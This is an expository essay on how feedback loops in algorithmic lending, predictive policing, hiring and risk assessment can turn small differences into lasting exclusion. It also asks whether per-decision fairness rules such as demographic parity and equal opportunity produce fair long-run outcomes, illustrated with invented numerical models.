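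Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm needn't exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, a candidate whom one firm narrowly rejects may be the next firm's first choice, because the people ranked above her have already been hired. Using many algorithms doesn't guarantee her a job either, since she could be every firm's second choice and never be hired.

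They also dispute that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude an entire racial or other social group. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would guarantee that the group it ranked last got no jobs. But if no algorithm ranked a whole group last, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, while a mix of algorithms still could by chance.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers is weaker for lending. They accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm takes anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They consider this unrealistic for hiring, because it would mean that using more algorithms created more jobs. But lenders often do use cutoffs, and the number of loans isn't fixed the way the number of vacancies is. If five lenders use different models rather than a shared one, more people will get at least one approval. As the table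 shows, some of them won't be able to repay, so lenders might respond by raising their cutoffs or prices.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to another objection, that a shared algorithm wastes information. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off if every firm adopts it. A single algorithm has no others to make up for its mistakes, and it tends to favor familiar kinds of applicants over those about whom less is known. Combining many algorithms into one could solve the first problem, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

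When lenders rely on the same record, a mistake can become permanent because they lose the information that would correct it. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant can still learn from her payments to other lenders. But if every lender makes the same mistake and refuses her, there are no such payments to see.

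## When does a small difference grow into lasting exclusion?

If every lender refuses someone, her chances of borrowing again depend on what happens to her record while she can't borrow. With three small models (a cutoff, a forecast and an urn), we can change one assumption at a time and see whether she stays shut out. The models use invented numbers, so they illustrate possible effects of a feedback loop but not how common those effects are.

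### A cutoff that becomes a trap

Suppose every lender refuses anyone with a score below 650 and makes one decision about each person a year. A repaid loan adds 10 points, a default subtracts 40, and a refusal subtracts 2. Everyone who gets a loan has a 90% chance of repaying it.

Carla starts at 645. Lenders refuse her, her score slips to 643 and then 641, and she never borrows again. Dan starts at 655 and gets a loan. If he defaults, his score falls to 615 and he can never borrow again either. He needs four repayments in a row before he can default and still qualify for another loan, because only at 695 would losing 40 points leave him above the cutoff. The chance of four repayments in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

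Even then, two defaults close together could shut him out. His chance of staying above the cutoff for good follows a simple rule:

safe(score) = 0.9 × safe(score + 10) + 0.1 × safe(score − 40)

Here "safe" is zero for any score below 650 and approaches one at very high scores. If scores have no upper limit, the rule gives these results:

| Starting score | Chance of permanent exclusion |
|---|---|
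| 645 | 100% |
| 655 | 44% |
| 695 | 15% |
| 755 | 3% |

Most of the risk of exclusion comes in the first few years. The average loan adds 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points, so people who get through those years tend to end up safely above the cutoff. If Dan repays ten loans in a row, he will have a score of 755 when Carla has 625. Their scores will then differ by 130 points, although they began 10 points apart and are equally reliable.

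Now suppose a year of refusal adds 5 points instead of removing 2. Carla reaches 650 after one year and gets a loan. If Dan defaults on his first loan, he returns to the cutoff in seven years. Each time borrowers return to the cutoff, they have a 56% chance of never falling below it again, so everyone eventually escapes the trap, although some people wait a long time.

A refusal can trap someone without lowering their score, as long as it doesn't raise it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses the same three-part rule and assumes that being refused a loan leaves the score unchanged. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same assumption, with a repayment adding one point and a default removing one. Under these rules, anyone who falls below a fixed cutoff stays there.

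In some models of who applies, exclusion is less likely to last. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), each approval encourages further applications from the same group, but only about 14% of that effect remains one period later. A group that lenders keep refusing still applies at a base rate, which depends on its wealth relative to everyone else's. Refusals therefore reduce the group's share of applicants, but not necessarily to zero.

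Real credit systems have both kinds of rule. Old late payments eventually disappear from a credit file, which helps people recover, but someone with no open accounts can lose their FICO Score. Carla's trap also depends on every lender using the same cutoff. A lender that accepted scores of 600 would let her start rebuilding her credit, probably at a higher interest rate.

### A forecast that makes itself true

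The cutoff model keeps everyone's reliability fixed. Suppose instead that a lender charges more when it expects more defaults, and that the higher price causes some. For one group of similar borrowers:

default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × forecast

The lender starts with a forecast of 0.10 and prices its loans accordingly, and 15% of the borrowers default. Its analysts retrain the model, which now forecasts 0.15, and 17.5% default. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 0.20. At 0.20, the forecast matches the default rate and retraining no longer changes it, but half of the defaults happen only because the lender expects them and sets its prices to match.

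If the lender refuses anyone with a forecast above 0.18, it will stop lending to the group after the third retraining, when the forecast reaches 0.1875. It will then collect no more repayment data on the group, even though 10% of its members would default if the lender treated them as safe.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model *θ*. In the example, *θ* is just the forecast. They then distinguish two kinds of model:

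- A *performatively stable* model has the smallest average error on the data that its own use produces. If *θ* is stable, no other model fits *D*(*θ*) better, so retraining returns the same model.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest average error after allowing for the fact that a different model would produce different data. It minimizes the error of *θ* on *D*(*θ*), with both changing together.

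The forecast of 0.20 is stable but not optimal. If *f* is the forecast and *p* the default rate, the average squared error is:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = 0.10 + 0.3*f*

This is 0.16 at the stable forecast and 0.10 at the optimal forecast, which is zero. Retraining would never lead the lender to the optimal forecast. If the lender did forecast zero, 10% of borrowers would default, and its analysts would conclude that a forecast of 0.10 fitted the data better.

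An "optimal" forecast minimizes only the forecaster's error, which can mean treating people more unequally. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is a coin flip whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For a lending version with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of one type of borrower and 30% of another would default if the lender treated them alike, and that forecasting a difference widens it slightly. The stable forecasts are then 72.2% and 27.8%, while the optimal ones are 75% and 25%. The optimal forecasts overstate the difference, but using them pushes the two default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

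### When does retraining settle?

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. *γ* is the least the error measure curves upward as the model moves away from its best fit, and *β* is the most the measure's slope can change for a given change in the model or the data. For squared error and a single forecast, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the condition is that *ε* is less than one. In the lending example *ε* is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable forecast.

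If the effect is stronger, the forecast can keep rising with each retraining. Suppose the default rate is 0.02 + 1.2 × forecast, up to a maximum of 100%. A lender that starts with a forecast of 2% sees 4.4% of borrowers default, then 7.3% after retraining on that result. After the thirteenth retraining, the forecast and the actual default rate are both 100%.

A strong balancing loop may never settle. In another example from the same paper, everyone has the bad outcome if the forecast is below 50%, and nobody does if it is 50% or more. Something like this could happen if a hospital gave extra care only to patients with a high predicted risk, and the care always worked. If the model were retrained on only the latest outcomes, its forecast would alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*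 that retraining on earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems. No stable forecast exists in the hospital example, but averaging all the past outcomes would bring the forecasts close to 50%.

The model a system settles on may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* is the most the error can change when the outcome changes by one unit. The guarantee is therefore less useful the more forecasts affect outcomes. In the lending example, it allows a gap of 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.2. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also emphasize that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly.

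The effect in real lending is probably smaller than in the example. Replacing 0.5 with 0.13, Duarte and Fonseca's minimum self-fulfilling share for people with derogatory marks, would make the forecast settle at 11.5% instead of 20%. That is a modest increase for the group, but it could still matter to people near a cutoff.

### An urn that magnifies early luck

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same color, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw rises from a half to two thirds.

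The share of red balls eventually settles, because one more ball hardly matters among thousands. It is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%. Two urns that started out identical can end up one 5% red and the other 95% red because of a few early draws.

The outcome depends on how much each draw counts. If *k* is the number of balls added each time, the final share of red follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/*k*. (A fraction of a ball is fine in mathematics.)

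| Balls added per draw (*k*) | Chance of red after one red draw | Urns that end up over 90% one color |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, applies this model to people whom courts or parole officers assess repeatedly. Suppose a parole officer labels someone high risk and imposes a curfew. The curfew makes it harder to keep a job, which makes the same label more likely at the next meeting. When each decision has little effect (*k* = 0.1), people who start with a 50% chance of the high-risk label stay near 50%, but when each has a large effect (*k* = 10), most drift toward 0 or 100%, even though they were identical at the start. A validation study that follows people for a year or two after one assessment could miss this divergence.

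Evidence supports some parts of the urn model. Laufer cites research by Dobbie and colleagues in Philadelphia, where detention before trial increased convictions and reduced later income. But the model as a whole is, in Laufer's words, "purely theoretical". One important limitation is that only the label changes a person's future risk in the model, so nobody can lower their score by keeping the rules. The model also gives old and new decisions the same weight, whereas the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use before trial, has a specific factor for missed court dates in the past two years.

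### Patrols and the records they create

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn in which red balls are crime records from area A and black balls are records from area B. Each day, the software draws a ball and sends one officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add a ball of that color.

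If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn behaves like the ordinary one, only more slowly, because some days add no ball. The patrols settle into a lasting split that depends on the initial records and on luck, and the police never discover that the areas are alike. If they chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day, their records would eventually show equal rates.

With unequal crime rates, the result is more extreme. If *n* is the number of records from an area and *λ* the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the chance that the next record comes from A is:

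*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ / (*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ + *n*ᵦ*λ*ᵦ)

The crime rate affects new records twice, first through the existing records that determine where officers go and again through what officers find there. Suppose the rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If police matched patrols to crime, B would get 52.4% of them. But Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, because whatever share of the records B has now, its share of new records will on average be a little higher.

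B can take a very long time to pull far ahead. If each area starts with 100 records and records never expire, then on an average path B will have about 1,260 records when A has 1,000, or 56% of the total. B wouldn't reach 90% until the two areas together had trillions of records. Deleting old records would speed this up, because the early, balanced ones would no longer count.

The feedback loop is faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on estimates of actual drug use, 56.7% of patrols should go to the first neighborhood, but the simulation moved toward sending all of them there.

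Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they can enter the records without a patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland neighborhood about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, area B would get 53.6% of patrols instead of all of them. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

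One proposed correction is to leave some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the records. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police would leave out 90% of the crimes discovered there, and only 10% of those discovered in the other area. The two areas' records then grow in proportion to their crime rates. With this filter, simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, produced predictions that fluctuated around the right level.

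### Why policing and lending fail differently

If police wrongly suspect an area, they patrol it, find some crime, and accumulate records that seem to support the suspicion, so their mistake can grow. A lender's mistake more often stays the same size, because a lender that wrongly suspects a group refuses its members and doesn't learn whether they would have repaid.

This affects which remedies can work. Police can adjust for how often they visited each area, as long as they visited both, but a lender that refused everyone in a group has no outcomes from that group to adjust. Deleting old records helps Carla if an old default is keeping her below the cutoff, but it can make patrols concentrate in one area faster.

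Whether the records mostly show successes or failures also matters. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) studies an employer with one job and two workers, each either good or bad at it. Suppose worker A has a 51% chance of being good and worker B a 50% chance, and the employer would rather hire either of them than leave the job empty. The employer starts with A.

In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, good workers occasionally have a big success and bad workers never do. Each day without one slightly lowers the employer's estimate of the chance that A is a good worker. If good workers average one success a year, this estimate falls to 50% after only about 15 days. A's initial advantage nearly disappears, because the employer treats the two workers equally from then on unless A has already had a success, which has a probability of about 2%.

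In other jobs, such as flying a plane, bad workers occasionally have a serious failure and good workers never do. Each day without a failure makes A look better, so the employer keeps A until one happens. There is a 51% chance that A never fails, in which case B never gets to work, even though the initial difference between them was only one percentage point.

The employer doesn't benefit from this unfairness. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), an employer in this model would prefer to learn from successes if it had the choice. Bardhi and colleagues show that even when wages can adjust, the disfavored group waits longer for work and earns less afterward.

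Credit files resemble the second kind of job in that on-time payments are routine and defaults stand out. But the result depends on scarcity. B has to wait because A holds the only job, and the gap grows as jobs become scarcer. By contrast, a lender that considers Ana a safe borrower can usually lend to Ben too.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

People may also respond to exclusion by making less effort to qualify. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how this can sustain unequal outcomes between two groups even if the groups start out identical.

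Suppose a good job is worth $10,000 to anyone who gets it, but only people who have trained can do it well. The cost of training varies evenly across people, from nothing to $10,000. Employers can't see who has trained, so they give a test.

| Test result | Trained workers | Untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30% | 0% |
| Unclear | 70% | 20% |
| Fail | 0% | 80% |

Suppose an employer loses four times as much from hiring an untrained worker as it gains from hiring a trained one. It will then hire someone only if it is at least 80% sure that she has trained. If her result is unclear, the employer can be that sure only if at least 53% of her group has trained.

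If employers believe that 80% of a group train, they accept unclear results. Training then raises a person's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth $8,000, so everyone whose training costs less than that will train, which is 80% of the group, as employers believed. If employers believe that only 30% of another group train, they insist on a pass. Training then raises a person's chance from zero to 30%, which is worth $3,000, so 30% of the group train, and this belief also turns out to be correct.

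In general, a belief confirms itself when:

share believed to be qualified = share whose cost is below reward × (chance if qualified − chance if not)

A situation that reproduces itself in this way is called an equilibrium, and this example has two. Small disturbances fade. For example, if employers believed that 40% of the second group had trained, they would still insist on a pass, and the share would return to 30%. But if they believed that 60% had trained, they would start accepting unclear results, and the share would rise to 80% and stay there.

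The low equilibrium is worse for the workers and for employers, who face fewer qualified applicants. But no single employer can end it, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury add that an employer could test how its own long-term staff respond to a different standard.

Something similar could happen in lending if people see less point in saving or paying down debt because they expect to be refused whatever they do. A cutoff just above someone's score may encourage her to improve, while one far above it may not. However, the hiring example requires employers to set different standards for the two groups. With a single standard and the same test results, both groups would have the same reason to train.

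A single standard can still favor one group if the same information means different things for different people. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to cover this. Microsoft Research gives an example in which qualified students from one group score above 1200 on the SAT, while qualified students from another score above 1500. A university that admits everyone above 1400 turns away some qualified students in the first group. Fewer students in that group then think it worthwhile to prepare, so fewer applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 are qualified. The university then raises its cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

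Better assessment can remove the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that if a single rule can identify every qualified person in every group, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone qualifies, and each group reaches its highest possible qualification rate there. Thin files make scores noisy, which leads lenders to misjudge applicants and may also weaken applicants' reason to become better borrowers.

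In the model by Bardhi and colleagues, a tiny initial difference is enough to exclude people, even without several equilibria. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) points out that in Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, discrimination occurs if and only if there is more than one equilibrium.

### Accurate decisions and a fixed number of places

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent exclusion either. In Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, an institution has a fixed number of places and always accepts exactly the people who will succeed. Each group's average score then changes as follows:

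next average = (1 − *α*) × current average + *β* × share accepted

The first term makes scores decline without new opportunities, and the second makes them rise with acceptances. The paper's example has one group of 100 people, another of 200, and 50 places, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 5. Individual scores vary around the group averages, following an exponential distribution.

Suppose the averages start at 1.6 for the smaller group and 1.7 for the larger. The institution accepts 15% of the first and 17% of the second. The difference between the averages then grows from 0.10 to 0.14, and to 0.20 a round later. By the ninth round it accepts only 1.5% of the smaller group, and by the tenth fewer than one in a thousand. The larger group's average approaches 2.5, and the smaller group's approaches zero. Every decision along the way is correct. (Equal acceptance rates would instead bring both averages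 to about 1.67.)

The model fits lending poorly in one respect. It defines success as being among the top 50, so whether one person would repay depends on everyone else's score. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't necessarily realistic, and offer it as proof that such cases exist.

Removing the limit on places doesn't always prevent exclusion. If the institution accepts everyone with a score of at least 3, the group that starts at 1.6 still falls to zero, while the other rises to 6.1. With a minimum score of 2, both groups rise to 7.7. Each group's outcome now depends on whether it starts high enough for acceptances to outweigh the decline, and no longer on how it compares with the other group.

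### How closely does American lending fit these models?

The models differ on a few assumptions that largely decide whether people recover, and American lending doesn't fall clearly on one side.

| | Exclusion tends to last when | Recovery is likelier when | American lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without credit | The record stays the same or gets worse | The record improves | Old late payments expire, but an inactive file can lose its score |
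| Other evidence | Every record depends on the decision-maker's own choices | Independent records exist | Bureaus share payments to other lenders, and some files include rent |
| Effect of a decision | One decision strongly affects later risk | The effect is weak | Noticeable for people with derogatory marks, undetected for others |
| Number of places | One person's gain is another's loss | Everyone who qualifies can succeed | Lenders have no fixed number of loans |
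| Reason to improve | Qualified people often fail anyway | Assessment is accurate | Scores are less accurate for people with thin files |

In Bakker and colleagues' data, the gap between lower and higher scorers narrowed slightly over 12 years, whereas a runaway feedback loop should widen it as people get older. Most of the immigrants in Cookson and colleagues' study soon got a score. Neither result suggests that small differences usually grow without limit, but these averages could hide a loop that traps only some people. People with derogatory marks are the most likely to be trapped, because a lower score seems to cause further defaults among them.

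## Does making each decision fair make the long run fair?

A lender that wants to avoid shutting out a group could adopt one of the fairness tests as a rule. It could approve the same share of every group (demographic parity), or the same share of the people in each group who would repay (equal opportunity). Both rules apply to decisions at the time the lender makes them. Whether a group is better off later depends on how the loans affect the borrowers, and a loan that ends in default can leave someone worse off than a refusal would.

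### Two break-even rates

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of lending. A refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *ρ*, the expected change in her score is:

75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*) = 225*ρ* − 150

This is zero when *ρ* is two thirds, so the borrower's break-even rate is 67%.

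The lender's break-even point is higher, because it can lose the amount it lent but gains only the interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the expected profit is *ρ* − 4(1 − *ρ*), which is zero when *ρ* is 80%. If a default costs ten times as much, the lender breaks even at 91%.

The 80% lender refuses an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying because it would expect to lose money, even though a loan would raise her score by 19 points on average. Everyone whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80% is refused a loan that would, on average, raise their score. Below 67%, a loan is bad for both sides. At 60%, for example, it lowers the borrower's score by an average of 15 points.

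These averages hide a lot of variation. Among applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, one in four would lose 150 points.

### The outcome curve

Suppose a lender serves two groups, newcomers and long-time residents. The newcomers fall into five equal bands, and the lender approves the safest band first.

| Share of newcomers approved | Repayment rate in the last band added | Change in newcomers' average score |
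|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 55% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 35% | −5.3 |
| 100% | 15% | −28.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of the last column against the first an outcome curve. It rises as long as the next applicants to be approved are above the borrower's break-even rate, then falls. The newcomers' average score rises if the lender approves fewer than about 73% of them, stays the same at about 73%, and falls if the lender approves more.

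A lender interested only in profit would approve just the first band, raising the average by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender never lowers a group's average score, provided the lender's break-even rate is higher than the borrower's. But it may approve far fewer people than would raise the average the most.

Now suppose the residents' five bands repay at rates of 96%, 94%, 92%, 90% and 60%, so the lender would choose to approve 80% of them. If newcomers make up a tenth of all applicants, the most profitable way to achieve demographic parity is to approve 80% of both groups, because turning away good residents would cost more than the newcomers' defaults. The newcomers' average score then falls by about five points. If the groups were the same size, the lender would approve 40% of each, which is the rate in the table that is best for newcomers. The same rule can therefore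 help or harm a group depending on its share of applicants.

Equal opportunity has a milder effect here. If newcomers were a tenth of applicants, the lender would approve about 67% of them, and their average score would rise by four points, which is still less than it would rise with no fairness rule.

Equal opportunity can also lead to a decline, and Liu and colleagues find that neither rule is always better. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of that group are almost certain to repay and the rest are almost certain to default. A profit-seeking lender already approves nearly everyone in the group who would repay, perhaps a larger share than in the advantaged group. It could then equalize the two groups' shares partly by refusing some people in the disadvantaged group who would repay.

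### What happened with real scores

Liu and colleagues tested the three policies on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, using the score distributions and repayment rates of Black and White Americans. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit maximization had about the same effect on that average, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender was more cautious with everyone, and none of the policies lowered the average.

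The repayment rates in this test came from data, but the 75-point gains and 150-point losses were assumptions. The lender also used a separate cutoff for each race, which may be illegal.

Both rules are more likely to help if scores understate a group's reliability, because a profit-seeking lender then approves too few of its members. The immigrants in Cookson and colleagues' study seem to be such a group, since their scores were slightly too low. The argument is weaker for Black borrowers, who defaulted more often than White borrowers with the same score in Bakker and colleagues' data.

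Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender decides how much profit it will give up and raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can within that limit. In the invented example, the lender would approve 40% of newcomers and earn half as much from them as before. The approach requires a good estimate of how loans affect scores, which neither fairness rule needs.

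### Fair in every round, unfair overall

Liu and colleagues model only one round of lending, partly because over longer periods wider economic changes might outweigh the effects of lending. D'Amour and colleagues extended the model to many rounds. In *ML-fairness-gym*, D'Amour's co-author Srinivasan (2020) describes a lender that satisfied equal opportunity in every round but not over the whole simulation.

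This can happen because the number of reliable applicants in each group changes over time. Suppose a lender approves 50% of reliable applicants from both groups in a strict year and 90% in a generous one. If 80 reliable newcomers apply in the strict year and 20 in the generous year, the lender approves 58 of the 100. If 20 reliable residents apply in the strict year and 80 in the generous year, it approves 82. Each year's decisions pass the test, but over the two years a reliable newcomer is much less likely to get a loan than a reliable resident.

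According to *Simulating Eutopia*, D'Amour and colleagues also found that the equal-opportunity lender harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while the profit-maximizing lender did not.

### When equal treatment narrows a gap

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues ask how approval changes a person's chance of being qualified next time. Approval may give people resources that help them qualify, which the researchers call the "leg-up" effect. Approval may also make people less motivated to stay qualified.

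The table gives invented numbers for each case. For simplicity, a person's chance of being qualified next time depends only on their group and the lender's decision.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Residents qualified next time: if approved / if refused | 80% / 50% | 50% / 80% |
| Newcomers qualified next time: if approved / if refused | 70% / 40% | 40% / 70% |
| Gap if the lender approves 60% of residents and 40% of newcomers | 16 points | 4 points |
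| Gap if it approves 50% of each | 10 points | 10 points |

Equal approval rates narrow the gap between groups when approval helps people and widen it when approval makes them complacent. Zhang and colleagues prove a long-run version of this for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. They assume that equally qualified people have similar scores regardless of group, and that the system has a single equilibrium.

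The results are harder to predict if equally qualified people from different groups tend to have different scores. Either rule can then cause a gap between two groups that would have become equally qualified without it. Demographic parity can also overcorrect and leave the other group less qualified.

The researchers ran a similar simulation of sentencing, using data from COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. When they assumed that prison made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate did not settle in 29% of the 125 variants they tried. When they assumed that prison made people more likely to reoffend, the rate always settled, and imprisoning fewer people lowered the rate in 99% of variants.

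Which effect dominates in lending probably depends on the borrower. In Burke and colleagues' trial of credit-builder loans, people without existing loans fared better, while those with existing loans fared worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that when the effects are mixed, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

### Can a fairer policy also be better for the lender?

When a lender tests fairness rules on past data, the rules usually cost it money. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* examines the conditions under which that cost disappears once people's scores have changed in response to the lender's decisions.

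The researchers give fairness a weight, *λ*, between 0 and 1. The lender then chooses the cutoffs that minimize:

(1 − *λ*) × lender's loss + *λ* × unfairness

They apply those cutoffs, let scores change, and apply the same cutoffs to the new scores. A policy is a poor choice if a fairer one is better for the lender or borrowers in this second round and worse for neither.

In the paper's main simulation, a default costs the lender five times the profit on a repaid loan, so the lender breaks even on average with an applicant who has an 83% chance of repaying. If repaying would raise her chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, that loan would have an expected profit of 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4, in units of the profit on one repaid loan. She has an 83% chance of repaying the first loan, so accepting her now adds about 0.33 to the lender's expected later profit. If she defaults, the lender can refuse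 her next time and lose nothing more.

A lender can therefore gain from setting its cutoff slightly below the break-even point, as long as repayment makes borrowers safer. The comparison covers only the second round, so it leaves out the lender's first-round losses on the extra loans. Those losses are tiny just below the break-even point but grow as the cutoff falls.

The result also depends on what "fairer" means. Under one version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, the lender tries to reduce the refusal rate of the group that lenders refuse most, and never has to refuse more people from the other group. Under an egalitarian version, the lender tries to close the gap between the groups' refusal rates, which it can do partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group. In a simulation with the 2003 credit scores, the egalitarian version raised the cutoff for White applicants from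 about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. The lender lost more by refusing good White borrowers than it gained by lending to more Black applicants, so it did best with a weight of zero.

Under the Rawlsian version, some weight on fairness was always better than none. The researchers varied the number of points a borrower gained by repaying, while deducting 150 for a default and 50 for a refusal. With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655.

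| Points gained by repaying | Repayment rate below which a loan lowers the expected score | Fairness weight below which a fairer policy was better | Black applicants' cutoff at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 67% | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.27 | 550 |

The cutoff for White applicants did not change. The more borrowers gain from repaying, the stronger the case for lending to more of the disadvantaged group. But a much lower cutoff may mean lending to people whose chance of repaying is below the rate in the second column, so "better" here doesn't guarantee that borrowers' scores rise.

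### When the lender gains because borrowers get worse

If the lender judges its decisions by their accuracy, counting it as a mistake to refuse someone who would have repaid, its results can even improve because its borrowers have become less reliable.

Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender is equally likely to be wrong whether it approves or refuses her. It approves her, she defaults, and her chance of repaying another loan falls to 20%. If the lender now refuses her, its chance of being wrong is only 20%, down from 50%, because she is in a worse position.

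The researchers simulated an extreme case in which defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy improved, but a measure based on the profits and losses from its loans did not.

Equal opportunity has a similar weakness because it counts only refused applicants who would have repaid. If refusal damages people's finances badly enough, fewer of them would repay, and the lender appears to turn away fewer good borrowers.

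### Who applies, and how often

None of these models lets lending decisions affect how often people apply. *Simulating Eutopia* adds this effect, along with borrowers' wealth. Its simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting characteristics drawn from a dataset on income, and the men start out wealthier. Repaying a loan makes a borrower richer, and people in wealthier groups apply more often.

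The researchers trained lenders with different goals and averaged the results over ten runs. These three lenders learned to take people's reactions into account:

| Lender's goal | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
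| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal approval made little difference because the lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly the same rate. But men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. By the end of the simulation, only 1.8% of women received a loan in each period, and that share had been falling. Under the equal-opportunity goals, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan.

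A lender that learned without accounting for people's reactions came to approve almost everyone, which treats men and women equally by any of the usual fairness tests. Even so, the wealth gap between them was about 3,150 because men applied more often.

Basing the lender's reward on wealth did not always work either. When the researchers rewarded the lender for raising the poorer group's wealth, instead of penalizing the gap, women's wealth grew ten times as fast as men's, and the final gap was about 3,080. When they rewarded it for raising the approval rate of creditworthy applicants in whichever group had the lower rate, the average gap was only 208, though the results varied enormously between runs.

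The simulation probably makes generous lending look safer than it is. Only the lender loses money when a borrower defaults, and each person's chance of defaulting stays the same throughout. This leaves out the main danger in Liu and colleagues' model, which is that a bad loan harms the borrower.

### How much depends on invented score changes?

One objection to this research is that its conclusions follow from rules the researchers made up. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), researchers in this field typically propose a model of how a population changes, use it to expose unfairness, and suggest a fairer policy. They seldom estimate the model from data on people followed over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities they rely on can be extremely hard to measure. Raab and Liu write that realistic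 modeling of how group disparities change "remains an open problem".

Liu and colleagues' guarantee about profit-seeking lenders depends heavily on the assumed score changes. If repaying a loan added 20 points instead of 75, the borrower's break-even rate would rise from 67% to 88%. A profit-seeking lender with a break-even rate of 80% would then approve some people whose scores would fall on average, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

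One reply is that a single plausible counterexample can disprove the claim that fair decisions always help the group they are meant to protect, even if the model's numbers aren't realistic. Testing a rule on old data also assumes that lending doesn't affect what happens next, and the evidence on self-fulfilling default suggests that this is false for some borrowers.

*Simulating Eutopia* defends simulation because ordinary credit datasets record what happened under one lending policy and can't show how people would respond to another. Testing a policy on real borrowers could also mean using one that the lender expects to harm them. These are good reasons to run simulations, but they don't make the results more accurate.

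The lender in the 83% example gains from a slightly lower cutoff if repayment makes borrowers safer by any amount. But how far it should lower the cutoff depends heavily on the numbers.

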